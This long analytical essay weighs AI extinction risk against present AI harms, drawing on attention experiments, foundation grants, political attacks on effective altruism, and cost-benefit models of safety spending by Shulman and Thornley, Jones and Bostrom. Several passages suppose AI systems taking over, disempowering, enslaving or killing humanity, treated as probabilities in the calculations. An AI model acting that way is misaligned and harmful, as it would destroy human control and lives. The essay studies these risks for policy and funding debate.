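One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI. The paper's examples are also selective. Newsom signed a narrower law on catastrophic risk a year later. The paper concedes that real trade-offs can exist. For instance, someone worried about bias may want developers to clean their training data, while someone worried about an AI takeover may think this would achieve nothing.

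### What headlines do to people's worries

The best experiments on attention are by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online surveys they ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

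The researchers assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, one group about existential risks from AI, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. To keep the style the same, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later surveys, they also rated how likely these outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

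The table shows how ratings differed between people who read headlines about existential risks and people who read nothing. The p-value, corrected for the many hypotheses tested, is the chance of finding a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Survey | Scale | Difference | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
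| AI's capability to cause existential harms | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
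| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential harms. Nearly all the ratings for immediate harms also rose slightly, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. The exception is the second survey, in which people who had read about existential risks thought immediate harms would matter less. That result only just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it should be taken seriously. But it did not recur in the larger third survey, whose figures make a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale unlikely. In every group of the third survey, participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

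These experiments measured how people felt just after reading five headlines, not after years of news coverage. A parliamentary committee that spends a morning on superintelligence also can't spend that morning on housing algorithms, even though individuals can worry more about both at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly treats the Zurich results as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

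In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. They report that concern rises when messages deal with lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health, and that warnings about extinction have not led to sustained public action. The researchers work for advocacy groups and a campaign agency, so they have a practical interest in what persuades people. If they are right, even a group that cares only about extinction has a reason to talk about present harms such as unemployment.

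### Searches, laws and grants

Evidence about institutions is thinner. Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on an analysis of whether AI ethics, the field concerned mainly with present harms, had declined. It was posted online in 2023, after open letters and public warnings that spring had put extinction in the news.

Few signs have been found in policy that concern with extinction crowds out present harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as extreme risks, and members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes and workers' rights. The UK's AI Safety Summit that November fits critics' account better, because three of its four discussions of risk dealt with subjects connected to extinction. The organizers said that other international bodies and national governments were already handling present harms. According to *How could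 the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

The analysis also used Google searches since January 2022 to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in other subjects. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk was associated with a rise of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright. A rise of 0.3 would move a subject from average interest to about the 62nd percentile. Most of the other estimates were too close to zero to show whether there was an effect. This is weak evidence, because ChatGPT made people curious about AI in general, and the statistical model may not have separated that curiosity from the effect of the warnings.

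Grants to two of the critics' own organizations grew. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave a further $1.33 million over three. Its grants to DAIR rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. Per year, that is

$570,000 ÷ 5 = $114,000, then $1,330,000 ÷ 3 ≈ $443,000 for the League,

$1,000,000 ÷ 3 ≈ $333,000, then $1,100,000 ÷ 2 = $550,000 for DAIR.

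The Ford Foundation may have decided on these grants months earlier, before extinction was in the news, and nobody knows what it would have given without that coverage. But the later launch of the $500 million Humanity AI initiative also makes it unlikely that large foundations were abandoning work on present harms.

### When money counts as diverted

A grant for AI safety takes money from work on present harms only if the donor would otherwise have funded that work. Suppose a donor gives $100 million to AI safety. If she had never worried about extinction, she would have given $80 million to malaria charities, $18 million to farm animal welfare and $2 million to work on algorithmic bias. Her concern with extinction then cost malaria charities 40 times as much as it cost work on bias.

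The largest funder's history fits this example. In 2014 Karnofsky named global poverty and animal welfare, not discrimination by software, as the causes he would otherwise have favoured. The people with the best claim to have lost money to longtermism are therefore probably families in malarial regions. This is a serious objection to the ranking, but Buolamwini makes a different one.

Work on present harms could still lose money in other ways. Some donors set a total budget for AI before choosing among projects, so funding work to prevent a takeover leaves less for fairness. Within alignment research, for example, Müller and Spielkamp say that long-term work takes so much of the funding that researchers may neglect chatbots that manipulate their users' emotions. Safety groups may also hire researchers who would otherwise have studied bias. To find out how often this happens, one could check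 whether foundations that took up extinction risk cut their other AI grants, or ask newly hired safety researchers what jobs they turned down.

Critics who complain about where funding goes may also mean the share that goes to present harms. Suppose groups working on these harms receive $50 million of the $100 million spent on all AI risks, and a few years later receive $100 million of $1.1 billion. Their income has doubled, but their share has fallen from half to 9%. Although the new safety money did not come out of these groups' budgets, it can still shift attention away from present harms, because a senator's office looking for an AI expert is now much more likely to find one whose salary comes from a safety donor.

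### Attacks from opposite sides

In 2026, critics who agree on little else attacked the same donors. Left-wing critics think the donors are too comfortable with the existing economic order. Crary says longtermism has succeeded because it is compatible with the arrangements that produced today's dangers, and Jacobin accuses the movement of mostly funding itself.

Officials in the Trump administration see the donors as a threat to American power. Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" in September. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, called effective altruism dangerous. The administration wants to avoid regulation because it fears falling behind China, and because a slowdown in AI could bring down the stock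 market.

Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch argued in 2025 that longtermism suits Silicon Valley and political activity allied with it, "especially from the current US administration", and that companies can worry about superintelligence without endangering their profits. A year later, members of that administration were attacking effective altruists because their warnings might lead to rules that would hurt AI companies' shares, which weakens this argument.

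Some people who share the donors' concern about existential risk also criticize them. The *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* calls for spreading the power to support different approaches across the community, instead of leaving it with a few funders. Its signatories want a broader field, but they would not necessarily spend more on present harms.

The political attacks could hurt work on present harms in a way that few critics of longtermism foresaw. Forlini describes a worry that they will break up an emerging cross-party agreement on AI rules. If voters see all AI regulation as the project of an unpopular movement, a bill against biased hiring software could fail along with one against dangerous models. So far the campaign does not seem to have reassured the public, since hostility to AI appears to have grown after it began. But if it did persuade the donors to give up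 on AI safety, their money would be more likely to go to malaria and farm animals than to groups that work on present AI harms, such as the Algorithmic Justice League.

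## The case from cost-benefit analysis for people alive today

A government could pay for AI safety without taking a view on effective altruism or the far future. American agencies already decide how much to spend on safer roads and cleaner air by estimating how many deaths each measure would prevent and putting a dollar value on preventing them. Shulman and Thornley apply the same method to disasters that would kill billions of people.

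Officials price the prevention of one expected death at the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people pay to avoid small risks. They look, for example, at how much more workers earn in dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. In 2021 the US Department of Transportation used a central figure of $11.8 million and a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

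### A $400 billion programme

The calculation starts from Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If these are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is

0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 0.83,

so the chance of at least one is about 17%. Spread evenly over ten decades, that is about 1.85% per decade. Each disaster would kill at least 5 billion of the world's fewer than 9 billion people. An American's chance of dying in one during the next decade is therefore at least five-ninths of 1.85%, or about 1%. Shulman and Thornley put that at roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

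They then list things the US government could do about it. It could develop better protective equipment and prototype vaccines, monitor wastewater for new pathogens, take nuclear missiles off hair-trigger alert, and fund research on AI safety and governance. They expect all of this to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the decade's risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death then falls by about 0.055 percentage points. For 330 million people, valued at the low figure of $7 million each, that gives

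0.00055 × 330,000,000 = 181,500 lives,

181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion.

Government analysts discount benefits that arrive later. If the government pays everything at the start, gets the whole benefit ten years later and discounts at 7% a year, the programme is worth

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion.

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who were already alive in 2025. Their share is worth $517 billion, which is more than the programme costs.

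Most of these choices are cautious. The calculation uses the lowest value of a life and the highest discount rate that agencies recommend, and it leaves out foreigners and disasters that kill fewer than 5 billion people. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that cut, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

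### What the AI money would have to achieve

A cut of 0.1 percentage points is ten basis points, so the cautious version gives a value of $64.6 billion per basis point. That value counts only American lives, yet it is more than three times the $20 billion per basis point that Open Philanthropy expected to pay when spending its last dollar.

Very little of the $400 billion is for AI. The items on the list add up to about $320 billion, of which roughly $300 billion would go to biosecurity and up to $10 billion each to nuclear risk and AI. To be worth $10 billion, the AI work would have to lower the risk of catastrophe by

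$10 billion ÷ $64.6 billion ≈ 0.15 basis points,

or about one chance in 65,000. Ord's 10% per century is equivalent to about 105 basis points per decade, so the money would only have to remove around 0.15% of the AI risk.

The $64.6 billion figure follows from the number of Americans, the share who would die, the value of a life and the discount rate, so it does not depend on Ord's estimate of AI risk being right. His estimate still matters because no project can remove more risk than there is. If the chance of an AI catastrophe this decade were one basis point instead of 105, the same $10 billion project would have to remove about 15% of that risk to justify its cost.

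### The assumed inputs

Shulman and Thornley assert that the programme would cut the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, but they do not derive the figure. They ask readers to imagine a vast number of worlds that fit everything we know about ours in 2025, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. Removing about a twentieth of the decade's risk seems plausible for the programme as a whole. But they give no separate figure for AI, and more than nine-tenths of the money goes to biosecurity, so the programme could pass the cost-benefit test even if its AI research achieved nothing.

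The evidence is better for biosecurity work than for AI safety work. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19 seem to happen about once a century, and one estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic from 1% to 0.8% is therefore worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic measures cost. Nobody can make a similar calculation for AI, because there is no record of AI catastrophes.

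The 17% figure is also based on the assumption that every existential catastrophe caused by AI would kill at least 5 billion people. But Ord's 10% includes takeovers that leave most people alive. If such takeovers made up half of that 10%, expected deaths from AI would be about half as large. The calculation counts only deaths, not the survivors' loss of control over their future, so it doesn't support spending to prevent permanent disempowerment as such.

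Some of the easy gains may already have been made. Shulman and Thornley expected early spending to achieve a lot because the world was spending less than $100 million a year to prevent an AI catastrophe. Coefficient Giving alone now expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, as much as Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion would provide in a year. Economists also warn against judging catastrophes one at a time. A society that has removed one major danger will pay somewhat less to remove the next, according to the American Economic Association's summary of research by Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck.

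### Why longtermism would ask too much of voters

On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, reducing extinction risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) is worth 10 billion lives. At $7 million per life, that is $70 quadrillion, several hundred times annual world output. A government that accepted this argument, the best-known one for longtermism, would therefore find almost no project to reduce the risk too expensive.

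Shulman and Thornley call this "overshoot" and describe where it could lead. A government might pay researchers large salaries not to work on technologies that carry only a very small risk. It might build underground colonies, whose residents could never leave, to restart civilization after a disaster. It would pay for this by raising taxes and cutting Social Security, medical care, parks and sport. Voters would not keep such a government in office, so a democracy cannot base its policy on the argument.

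A policy based on cost-benefit analysis would not require people to pay much more than is in their own interest. The method is also familiar, because US agencies have had to use it to analyse major regulations since the Reagan administration, and courts have struck down rules that ignored the results. The main obstacle is that anyone who campaigns for a safer world bears a large part of the burden but gets only a tiny part of the benefit. Longtermists are willing to do that work for other people's sake, and Shulman and Thornley want them to campaign for this policy.

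They also argue that longtermists would lose little by settling for policy based on cost-benefit analysis, because the best ways to reduce existential risk already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, and each further measure reduces the risk by less. For example, if there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen spreads beyond 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, the total risk is 1%. If safer laboratories would halve the first chance and early detection would halve the second, either measure alone would remove half a percentage point, but adding the other would remove only another quarter of a point.

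This reasoning is convincing for pandemics but harder to apply to AI, because nobody knows whether $10 billion would buy most of the safety that money can buy or only a small part of it.

Ord rejects the charge that longtermism demands too much of people today. Many people believe that everyone matters equally, wherever they were born, but do not think their government should make them give up nearly everything for foreigners. Similarly, a longtermist can count future people equally and still limit the sacrifices that anyone may demand from people alive today. Ord proposed only that the world raise its spending on existential risk from less than 0.001% of output to at least a hundred times that, and perhaps eventually to 1%. He thought this was close to Shulman and Thornley's recommendation of $400 billion, which is about 2% of a year's American GDP.

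They replied that they had meant only the argument based on the enormous number of future lives, and agreed that other longtermist arguments need not overshoot. But a government cannot use those other arguments to work out how much risk $1 billion must remove to be worth spending. They added that the $400 billion would be spent over a decade, which is about 0.2% of GDP a year, a fifth of Ord's long-term target.

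Ord is right that longtermists can accept limits, but those limits then determine the budget instead of the size of the future. Cost-benefit analysis at least gives officials a definite price, though they still have to guess which projects are worth that price.

### Jones's model of AI spending

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how much a society should spend on AI risk if its members care only about themselves. Jones begins with COVID-19, which killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk and led Americans to give up about 4% of GDP. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the average American produces in a year.

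In his model, a typical person divides her income between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction. AI either kills everyone at the end of a set period or never does. Some of the risk is impossible to remove, and each extra dollar removes less of the rest than the dollar before it. In the baseline case:

- the risk is 1%, and the danger comes in ten years;
- money can remove at most half of the risk;
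- a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part;
- future generations count for nothing.

The table shows how much the model recommends spending in each of the ten years, and how the answer changes when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Recommended spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
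| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation, as large as today's, also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varying assumptions, including risks from 0% to 2%. The recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, usually because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. Counting one future generation raised the average to 18.4%.

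These shares look much too high on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years' income, or about $134,000 per person at $85,000 a year. In the baseline case, this spending lowers each person's risk of death from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The formula appears to measure the value of a life in years of income but the cost of safety in ten-year periods, which would understate the cost by a factor of ten.

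With matching units, the first dollar in the baseline case returns only about 40 cents, and the best amount to spend is zero. Spending nothing would probably be best in most of the simulations too. But the result is easy to reverse. The first dollar returns about $1.20 if one future generation counts, so at a 1% risk, a little concern for the next generation could decide whether any spending is worthwhile. If the risk is 5%, the lower of the two median answers in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the first dollar returns about $2, and people who care only about themselves should spend a great deal.

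Jones's model also assumes that safety spending achieves relatively little. In its baseline case, spending a full year of American GDP, about $31 trillion according to figures in Gilson (2026), a Stanford business school article, removes 25 basis points of risk, or about $1.2 trillion per basis point. Shulman and Thornley expect $400 billion to remove at least ten basis points, or at most $40 billion each. Removing one basis point of extinction risk saves an expected 33,000 American lives, worth $330 billion at $10 million per life. Even if the risk is only 1%, spending is therefore an excellent investment at Shulman and Thornley's price and a waste at Jones's. The case for large spending to protect people alive today depends heavily on how much safety a dollar buys, and neither estimate has much evidence behind it.

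Growiec and Prettner (2025) get a similarly large result from another economic model in *The Economics of p(doom)*, where a planner acting for society would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the danger, even if its estimated probability is very low. That is the most the planner would pay for complete safety, not an estimate of what safety costs. The planner also has an infinite time horizon, so the result does not isolate the interests of people alive now. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) adds that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people.

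The Australian minister Andrew Leigh cited Jones's result in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026) to argue that taking extinction seriously requires no "heroic ethical assumptions". He attributed low spending to countries waiting for others to pay. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, a $1 trillion programme that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but well worth it for a group of countries that shared the cost.

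### "You and everyone you know"

The same argument works without a model. In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, Scott Alexander (2022) pointed out that people under about 50 could well live to see AI powerful enough to kill them and everyone they know. He thought this would persuade people better than asking them to care about their descendants in the year 30,000. He also thought that longtermists and thoughtful people with shorter horizons seldom disagree about what to do.

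Alexander had to invent a case in which longtermists would disagree with people who count only those alive today. In it, someone can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or remove a 1% chance of a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, both options are worth 100 million lives to someone who counts only the living, but a longtermist would much prefer to prevent the war. Alexander doubted that anyone ever gets to make such a choice.

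The disagreement is more realistic if the war in his example would kill 9 billion people and leave a billion to rebuild. Someone who counts only people alive today would then value preventing it at 90 million lives, a tenth less than before. The longtermist would lose most of her reason to prefer preventing the war, unless she doubts that the survivors would recover.

Neel Nanda, who had just started working on AI safety at Anthropic, similarly argued in *Simplify EA Pitches to Holy Shit X-Risk* (2022) that two claims are enough to justify most of what effective altruists do about these risks. The claims are that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, and that engineered or natural diseases have at least a 0.1% chance. He put the figure for AI at more like 10% to 20%. He was sceptical of the total view, had some sympathy for person-affecting views and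 gave more weight to people alive now, but he thought this made almost no difference to what he should work on.

Nanda acknowledged that it is much easier to argue that something might kill almost everyone, or make civilization collapse for a time, than that it might kill everyone. He wrote that this distinction matters a lot to longtermists but much less to him, because a collapse would be terrible anyway. One commenter objected that a large risk does not justify the work unless someone also has a plan that will reduce it.

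MacAskill replied to Alexander that the agreement between the two groups is fragile. If progress in AI slowed, people who had joined out of fear for their own lives might leave. Others might decide that the benefits of AI to people alive today outweigh a small risk, and try to speed up its development. Fear of death also gives people no reason to worry about a future in which humans control AI but use it to make bad values permanent.

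### Deaths count, whether or not anyone survives

The judge Richard Posner made a cost-benefit case for preventing catastrophes in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). His basic method applies to disasters of any size. *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (Posner 2006) starts with a tsunami that kills 250,000 people once a century. That is an average of 2,500 deaths a year, enough to justify a moderately priced warning system.

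For larger disasters, Posner divided what people spend each year on prevention by the loss they would suffer. The result is the yearly probability at which that spending would be about right. *The Big One*, a review of the book (Parson, 2007), works through the example of an asteroid two kilometres wide that kills 1.5 billion people. At $2 million per life, the loss is $3 quadrillion. People were spending about $4 million a year to avoid asteroids, which would be about right if the chance of such a strike were one in 750 million a year. Astronomers put the chance at about one in 250,000, so Posner concluded that people should spend more.

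Posner estimated a smaller loss from extinction than from a smaller asteroid strike that most people would survive. A ten-kilometre asteroid would have killed all 6 billion people then alive, and he doubled the number to allow for lives that would never begin. But he valued each life at only $50,000, because he thought people care much less about risks below one in a million. That made extinction a loss of $600 trillion, a fifth of the loss from the smaller strike. Parson found none of Posner's reasons for the low value persuasive. At $2 million per life, extinction is eight times as bad as the smaller strike. Without the doubling, it is four times as bad, because it kills four times as many people.

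Parson thought the most important threshold was the destruction of advanced civilization, not the death of "the remaining hungry bands". Posner speculated that "superintelligent robots" might kill people, enslave them or put them in zoos, according to The Harvard Crimson. But he did not do a cost-benefit analysis of the threat because he thought it was decades away.

In Shulman and Thornley's figures, the value of reducing a disaster's risk is proportional to the number of people it would kill. Cutting the risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) is worth $64.6 billion if the disaster would kill 5 billion of 9 billion people, and about $116 billion if it would kill everyone. The survivable disaster therefore deserves more attention than extinction if it is twice as likely and equally easy to prevent.

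Comparing risks by expected deaths narrows the gap between AI and nuclear war. By Ord's estimates, the existential risk from AI is 100 times that from nuclear war. But if all of the AI risk were extinction risk, AI would cause 900 million expected deaths over the century (10% of 9 billion) and nuclear war 250 million (5% of 5 billion), making AI only 3.6 times as important. Shulman and Thornley accept that a longtermist government with the same budget would probably move money from nuclear risk to AI and pandemics.

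The difference is greatest for refuges where a few people could survive and rebuild. They could prevent extinction but would save hardly anyone alive today, so an ordinary cost-benefit test gives almost no reason to build them. Shulman and Thornley would fund them only as far as citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations. In one precedent for counting such moral commitments, the US Department of Justice included what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year, refuges and similar projects would get $1.65 billion a year, about 4% of what the main programme would cost.

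They want longtermists to accept that limit even in private lobbying, and to try instead to persuade other citizens to care more about the future. They fear that otherwise people will suspect longtermists of planning to impose heavy burdens on them and will shut longtermists out of politics altogether.

Catastrophes still far outweigh smaller harms in this kind of analysis. A 1% chance of death over ten years, at $7 million per life, costs each American about $7,000 a year. If AI fraud cost the average person $100 a year, the problem would be one-seventieth as large. But an agency compares each project's benefits with that project's costs, not with the size of other problems. A $50 million programme that prevented $200 million of fraud would pass the same test as AI safety research, and a government could fund both.

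## Where the ranking weakens if only present people count

Extinction doesn't always rank first for a donor who counts only people alive today. She may still fear it more than any other disaster, but she also has to consider how likely each danger is, how many living people it would kill and what else her money could do for them.

### Extinction against a disaster people survive

Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that AI kills all 8 billion people, and a 1% chance that terrorists use it to start a pandemic that kills 1 billion. The expected deaths are

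0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8 million,

0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10 million.

If only present people count, the pandemic ranks higher, although a longtermist who expected the survivors to recover would put extinction far ahead. Extinction kills eight times as many present people, so it ranks first if the pandemic is less than eight times as likely. The table shows how likely a survivable disaster must be to match extinction.

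| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Matching chance of a disaster that kills 1 billion | Matching chance of one that kills 5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 0.08% | 0.016% |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 0.8% | 0.16% |
| 1% | 80 million | 8% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 800 million | 80% | 16% |

According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%. A donor who agrees will probably rank extinction first whether or not she counts future people. If her estimate is lower and she counts only present people, she might not rank it first. Ord estimates that nuclear war would cause 250 million expected deaths over the next century, which is more than AI would cause if its chance of killing everyone were below 3.1%.

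She should also care when a disaster comes, because the later it comes, the fewer years people alive today will have left to lose. If their remaining lifespans are spread evenly from 0 to 80 years, extinction ten years from now would take about 31 years from each of them on average, while extinction at a random time in the next century would take only about 11. An AI catastrophe in ten years is therefore nearly three times as bad for them as an equally deadly danger spread over the century, and AI would outrank nuclear war at a risk of about 1.1% instead of 3.1%.

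Vitalik Buterin, the creator of Ethereum, has argued for prioritizing AI over engineered pandemics because a terrible pandemic would probably kill about 99.99% of people and leave enough survivors to recover, while AI would kill everyone. If only people alive today count, the difference is 800,000 deaths out of 8 billion, which gives a donor almost no reason to prefer one cause over the other.

If someone who counts only present people looks only at deaths, permanent disempowerment without mass death does not count. If she also counts how well people live, a takeover that halved the value of everyone's remaining years would be half as bad as extinction. A 0.2% chance of it would then be as bad as a 0.1% chance of extinction. She might not mind a takeover by AI rulers who kept people healthy and content, but she could consider one that enslaved them worse than extinction. She would not care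 whether the takeover was permanent or ended when the last person now alive died.

### AI safety against malaria nets

A philanthropist has to meet a higher standard of cost-effectiveness than a government. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, their $400 billion programme would save an expected 5 million lives worldwide, or one for every $80,000. That is well worth the cost to an agency that values a life at $7 million. But bednets save a life for about $4,000, so a philanthropist could save 20 times as many people per dollar by funding nets, as long as some people still needed them.

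In 2022 effective altruists debated whether someone who did not care about future people would still put existential risk first. The sceptical side compared rough estimates of the cost of saving a life. The figure for AI came from an old guess by 80,000 Hours that another $100 million a year could remove 1% of the risk. Over 30 years, and with Ord's 10% risk, that gives

$3 billion ÷ (8,000,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.01) = $375 per life.

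GiveWell's charities saved a life for about $4,500, while perhaps $450 spent on campaigns for farm animals did as much good as saving a human life. One published estimate put the cost of biosecurity at $104,000 per life saved, although the sceptic guessed that $1,000 was more accurate. These figures are so rough that a tenfold advantage could easily be an error, so the sceptic concluded that a strong preference for existential risk might depend on caring about future people.

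Dustin Moskovitz was not persuaded, and pointed out on Twitter that work on existential risk still came out 4 to 20 times better when future people were not counted, and that biosecurity work would also protect people from lesser outbreaks. Luke Muehlhauser, who by then worked at Open Philanthropy, agreed that this followed from the estimates. But he thought AI risk was much harder to reduce than the estimates implied, so a donor might have to value future people to prefer AI safety to bed nets.

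A donor can work out what an AI safety grant would have to achieve to match nets. Spending $1 million on nets saves 250 people, so a $1 million grant saves as many if it lowers the risk of extinction by

250 ÷ 8,000,000,000 ≈ 1 in 32 million.

But nets mostly protect young children, who have more years left than the average person. Rethink Priorities' figure of 19 healthy years per $1,000 gives 19,000 years for $1 million. If AI were to kill everyone in ten years, the people now alive would lose about 245 billion years between them. The grant then has to lower the risk by

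19,000 ÷ 245,000,000,000 ≈ 1 in 13 million.

That lowers the most she should pay for a basis point from $3.2 billion to $1.3 billion. If the field spends $1 billion a year and reduces risk at exactly that price, it lowers the risk by about 0.8 basis points a year. That is less than a thousandth of a 10% risk, but nearly 8% of a 0.1% risk. A donor who thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely therefore needs to believe that safety work is remarkably effective to justify funding it. Thorstad says that doubts about the danger from AI may make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive causes.

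Diminishing returns make it harder for spending on existential risk to save lives as cheaply as bed nets do. Perhaps the first $10 billion would lower the risk by one percentage point, which is $125 per life saved. The next point might take $100 billion, or $1,250 per life. If a third took $1 trillion, or $12,500 per life, nets would save three times as many lives per dollar.

With returns like these, the price of a basis point rises roughly in proportion to total spending. Suppose it was $100 million when the world spent $100 million a year on preventing an AI catastrophe. Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, which would raise the price to about $1 billion. At that price, the spending would do only slightly more good per dollar than nets by the stricter test. If donors from AI companies added $1.85 billion a year, the price would be about $2.9 billion, and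 nets would do more than twice as much good per dollar. The starting price is a guess based on what Linch was willing to pay, so the true price could be much lower or higher.

People who expect very powerful AI soon can reply that the argument from diminishing returns assumes donors will spend tens or hundreds of billions of dollars over several decades, and there may not be time for that. Nearly everyone killed by an AI catastrophe within five years would also be someone alive today. If the risk is high, reducing it by a given fraction saves more people. Removing a thousandth of the risk saves an expected 800,000 people if the risk is 10%, and 4 million if it is 50%. But researchers would also have less time to find anything that works, so each dollar is not necessarily more effective if AI arrives soon.

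### Why people facing death might want AI sooner

Delaying AI would give researchers more time to make it safe, but people who die during the delay cannot benefit from any medicine it might have brought. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates how long to wait if only people alive today matter. His answers differ greatly from the one he reached in 2003, when he counted future generations and calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of 10 million years.

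His simplest model gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, for a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, a launch raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise kill the patient.

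He then allows people to wait while the technology becomes safer. Suppose the risk is 20% and each year of research cuts it by a tenth, or 2 percentage points in the first year. In the model, 2.5% of people die during that year, and an immediate launch would have given each of them an 80% chance of a very long life. Waiting that year therefore also lowers the average person's chance of a very long life by about 2 percentage points. Waiting stops being worthwhile after eight months, when the risk has fallen to about 19%.

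The table gives the best delay when research removes a tenth of the risk each year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only length of life matters | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| People discount later years by 3% a year | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life is twice as good after a successful launch | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
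| People dislike gambling with their lives | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Bostrom expects research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it, because they can then test the system itself. He therefore suggests moving quickly to that point, then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment. He adds that a badly designed pause could do harm, for example by shifting the work to armies or becoming permanent, and that his models do not support any particular policy on their own.

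The idea has precedents. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading guide to Bostrom's earlier book, notes that a person-affecting view favours speed. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish people should accept a higher one.

The acceptable level of risk depends on how long a person expects to live. Under the formula behind the table's first row, someone with ten years left should favour launching once the risk falls to 48%, while someone with 70 years left should wait until it falls to 11%. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would also shorten the wait, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose.

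The model, however, overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It gives everyone a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, which would mean 200 million deaths a year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the population. Most people alive today will die decades from now. With an annual death rate of 0.8% to 0.9%, a starting risk of 20% would justify waiting about ten years instead of eight months.

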